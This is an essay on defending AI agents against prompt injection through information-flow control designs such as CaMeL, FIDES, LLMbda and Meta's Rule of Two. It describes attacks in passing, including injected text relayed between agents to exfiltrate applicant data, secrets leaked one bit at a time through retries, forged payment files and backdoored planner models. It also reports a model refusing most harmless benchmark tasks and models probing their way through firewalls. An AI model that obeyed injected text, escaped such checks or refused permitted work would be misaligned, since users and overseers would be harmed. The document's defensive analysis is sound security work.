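CaMeL's privileged model plans everything at the start. In Microsoft's FIDES, the planning model chooses one action at a time and can see some of the results before choosing the next. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of the people allowed to read it.

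When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. For example, if accounts and purchasing may read an order, and accounts and legal may read a contract, only accounts may read a summary of the two.

A conversation that takes in an untrusted invoice becomes untrusted as a whole, much as Biba's low-water-mark policy lowers a program's integrity level when it reads less trusted data. FIDES avoids this by storing the invoice under a name and showing the planning model only the name. It hides data only when it would change the conversation's label, so the model can still read the company's own order. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's context allows more flexible control over what the agent does.

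Under the basic rules, the agent may take an action with consequences only on the basis of trusted data, and may send information only to people allowed to read it. A company can relax the first rule for particular fields, for instance by requiring that a message's recipient come from trusted data but letting its text draw on a web page.

FIDES can also limit how much information from hidden data reaches the planning model. A quarantined model can answer a question about the invoice in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and the label records that form. A company might let an untrusted yes or no influence an action while excluding free text. This applies the 2ⁿ bound and has the same weakness, since one bit is enough to approve a £5 million invoice. Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their tests.

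With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded without rules, so the protection comes from the rules and not from hiding the data. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a simple agent with the same kind of checks, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

The formal guarantee covers only secrets that the agent copies directly. It does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools, from timing, or from the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would effectively forbid almost any publicly visible action once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret.

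Choosing one action at a time also uses many more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that work through a computer's screen. The version based on CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the one based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to the planning model at every step. Screens also gave attackers new ways to steer the agent along planned branches. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get past one of the added checks, and subtle changes to an image got past all of them.

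### Simpler patterns and the Rule of Two

A company with a narrow task may not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what more limited agents can do safely. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action, and they describe six design patterns that partly achieve this.

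| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Affect the choice, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
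| Dual LLM | One model reads without tools, and another acts without reading | Falsify the values that the first model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the action taken before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can cause a false yes, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have achieved the same result by submitting an invoice. The pattern works well here because a false yes gains the attacker nothing new, which would not be true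 if the model returned a false amount.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent may have any two of them in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and can send email. A hostile message could make it forward private emails to a stranger. To prevent this, its developers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have the user check each draft before it goes out. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might browse the web first, then gain access to internal systems once its developers have cut off its ability to communicate, as long as the change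 can't be reversed.

The invoice agent reads untrusted invoices and confidential orders, so under this rule it must not make payments unsupervised. The clerk's approval satisfies the rule, but whether it protects the company depends on the clerk. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail because someone approves a warning without thinking. It also says the rule is meant for the most serious consequences of an attack and doesn't prevent lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

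### Repairs and cheaper designs from 2026

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applications. Hostile text in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then included that text in its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

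Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and software keeps all tool output out of the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

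Garby and colleagues found gaps within a single CaMeL agent. CaMeL tags a variable when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, which can reveal just as much. The software that restarts a failed plan also runs outside the part that tracks tags. Because a secret can determine whether the rules block an attempt, repeated attempts could leak the secret one bit at a time.

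LLMbda, a small programming language, closes such gaps by attaching a label to every value. Its main security properties are proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the proofs cover the same program that runs the agent. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking runs, twice CaMeL's rate when CaMeL's rules were on. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, and both used the forged payment file.

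Much of the gain in completed tasks comes from endorsement, which lets the agent's program declare certain untrusted data trusted. The agent writes these declarations before it reads any untrusted data, so a supplier cannot add one. Without endorsement, completion with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. But endorsement also let the forged payment file through. The invoice company would face the same choice, since it cannot accept amounts from suppliers without endorsing some of their data.

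CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs, so a long job may fail at its last step after using a lot of computation. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before it starts. If the program could break a rule on some path, the extension sends the privileged model a description of that path so that the model can try again. It can also check rules about order, such as a rule that someone must phone the supplier before anyone proposes a payment to a new account. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

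Other designs restrict only the riskiest actions, so agents can still complete more of their tasks. Progent limits an agent to the tools its request requires, and ROPE checks whether sensitive details, such as a payee, can be traced to the user. Ma and colleagues found that each reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Even adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any type of task. These rates are still well above zero, and a company that handles 500 invoices a day might prefer a stricter design, even if it is less convenient. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

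### Whether to make models resist, restrict them or withhold the task

Developers disagree about how far to rely on the model itself. Some at Anthropic are very confident in it. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and a colleague suggested that the company's results amounted to defeating the "lethal trifecta", Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

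There is some evidence that models can resist attacks on their own, including Trajectory Labs' failed attempts on Claude Code. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. The researchers warn against treating this as general robustness, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed and adaptive ones have succeeded against every leading model in a large test. A model can also be too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the same benchmark's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks.

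Willison would like the optimists to be right but wants more independent confirmation. He reports a study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which suggests that the authority models give a text depends partly on its style, even when the text is marked as coming from an untrusted source. If so, training has to overcome a tendency that attackers can exploit by writing in the right style. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

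The companies that train the models also recommend restrictions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Meta says its Rule of Two is necessary until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the agent has, and to judge the possible damage on that basis. If a company cannot tolerate the risk, he advises against giving the agent the task.

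Capping the damage from each successful attack can reduce losses more than improving the model's resistance. Suppose 1,000 hostile invoices arrive in a year and 0.5% succeed. If conventional software caps each payment at £2,000, the expected loss is £10,000. Without the cap, if each success cost £5 million, the expected loss would be £25 million. A better model that cut the success rate by a factor of fifty would reduce that to £500,000, which is still fifty times the loss with the cap and the weaker model.

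The company should use both resistance, which makes successful attacks rarer, and restrictions, which limit the damage from them. The main disagreement is about tasks that no useful restriction fits. If a personal assistant is asked to deal with everything on a to-do list, its actions can't be fixed in advance because they depend on the list. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often on tasks like this. With GPT-4o-mini the rate was 87.5%, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for tasks that left less to outside text. For such an assistant, the choice is between trusting the model and doing without some of the service. It is reasonable to trust the model to sort photographs, but I would not trust it with a company's bank account.

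### Guarantees against more capable systems

A one-way optical link works equally well however intelligent the systems at either end are, because the light sensor at the receiving end can't emit light. Proofs about data flow have a similar strength. Garby and colleagues' guarantee holds even if an attacker has fully compromised the model, as long as its program contains no endorsements. Making a quarantined model more intelligent doesn't give it more tools. Tool developers still have to label their tools' data correctly and add a check to every dangerous action.

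CaMeL makes a stronger assumption about its privileged model, which is that the model will write a program that serves the user's request. A model with a backdoor from poisoned training data might write something else. The rules on each action would still apply, so a company that distrusts the model needs rules strict enough for the worst program the model could write. Similarly, a program full of endorsements can make Garby and colleagues' guarantee worthless, and they suggest that the surrounding software restrict or examine endorsements.

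More capable models make these designs easier to use because they write better programs without seeing the data, which probably explains why the strongest models lost fewer tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. But a more inventive model may also find more ways to do what the user asked by letting a file's contents control what happens. The program with a branch for every tool, for example, was a clever way to carry out a badly chosen request.

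Software sandboxes are more vulnerable to advances in hacking because they work only while nobody can exploit a flaw in them. Willison wrote in August 2026 that leading models were "astonishingly effective" at finding ways through firewalls when their instructions seemed to come from a credible source. The threat may therefore come from the model inside the sandbox, which can study its surroundings while it works.

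The same applies to the software that enforces a data-flow rule. People found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter by reading it, and a capable model could do the same. A proof that covers the running program, as with seL4 and LLMbda, removes many such gaps and leaves an attacker to look for errors in the proof's assumptions. Assumptions about hardware are an obvious place to look. In 2014 researchers showed that in some memory chips a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby data, a flaw that no proof about the kernel's code would have revealed.

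Human approval is likely to become a weaker safeguard as models improve, if they also become more persuasive. The company can partly compensate by giving the clerk less to judge. It can limit what the agent may propose for each order and check proposals by calling a phone number it already had on file, since neither safeguard depends on how convincing the proposal is.
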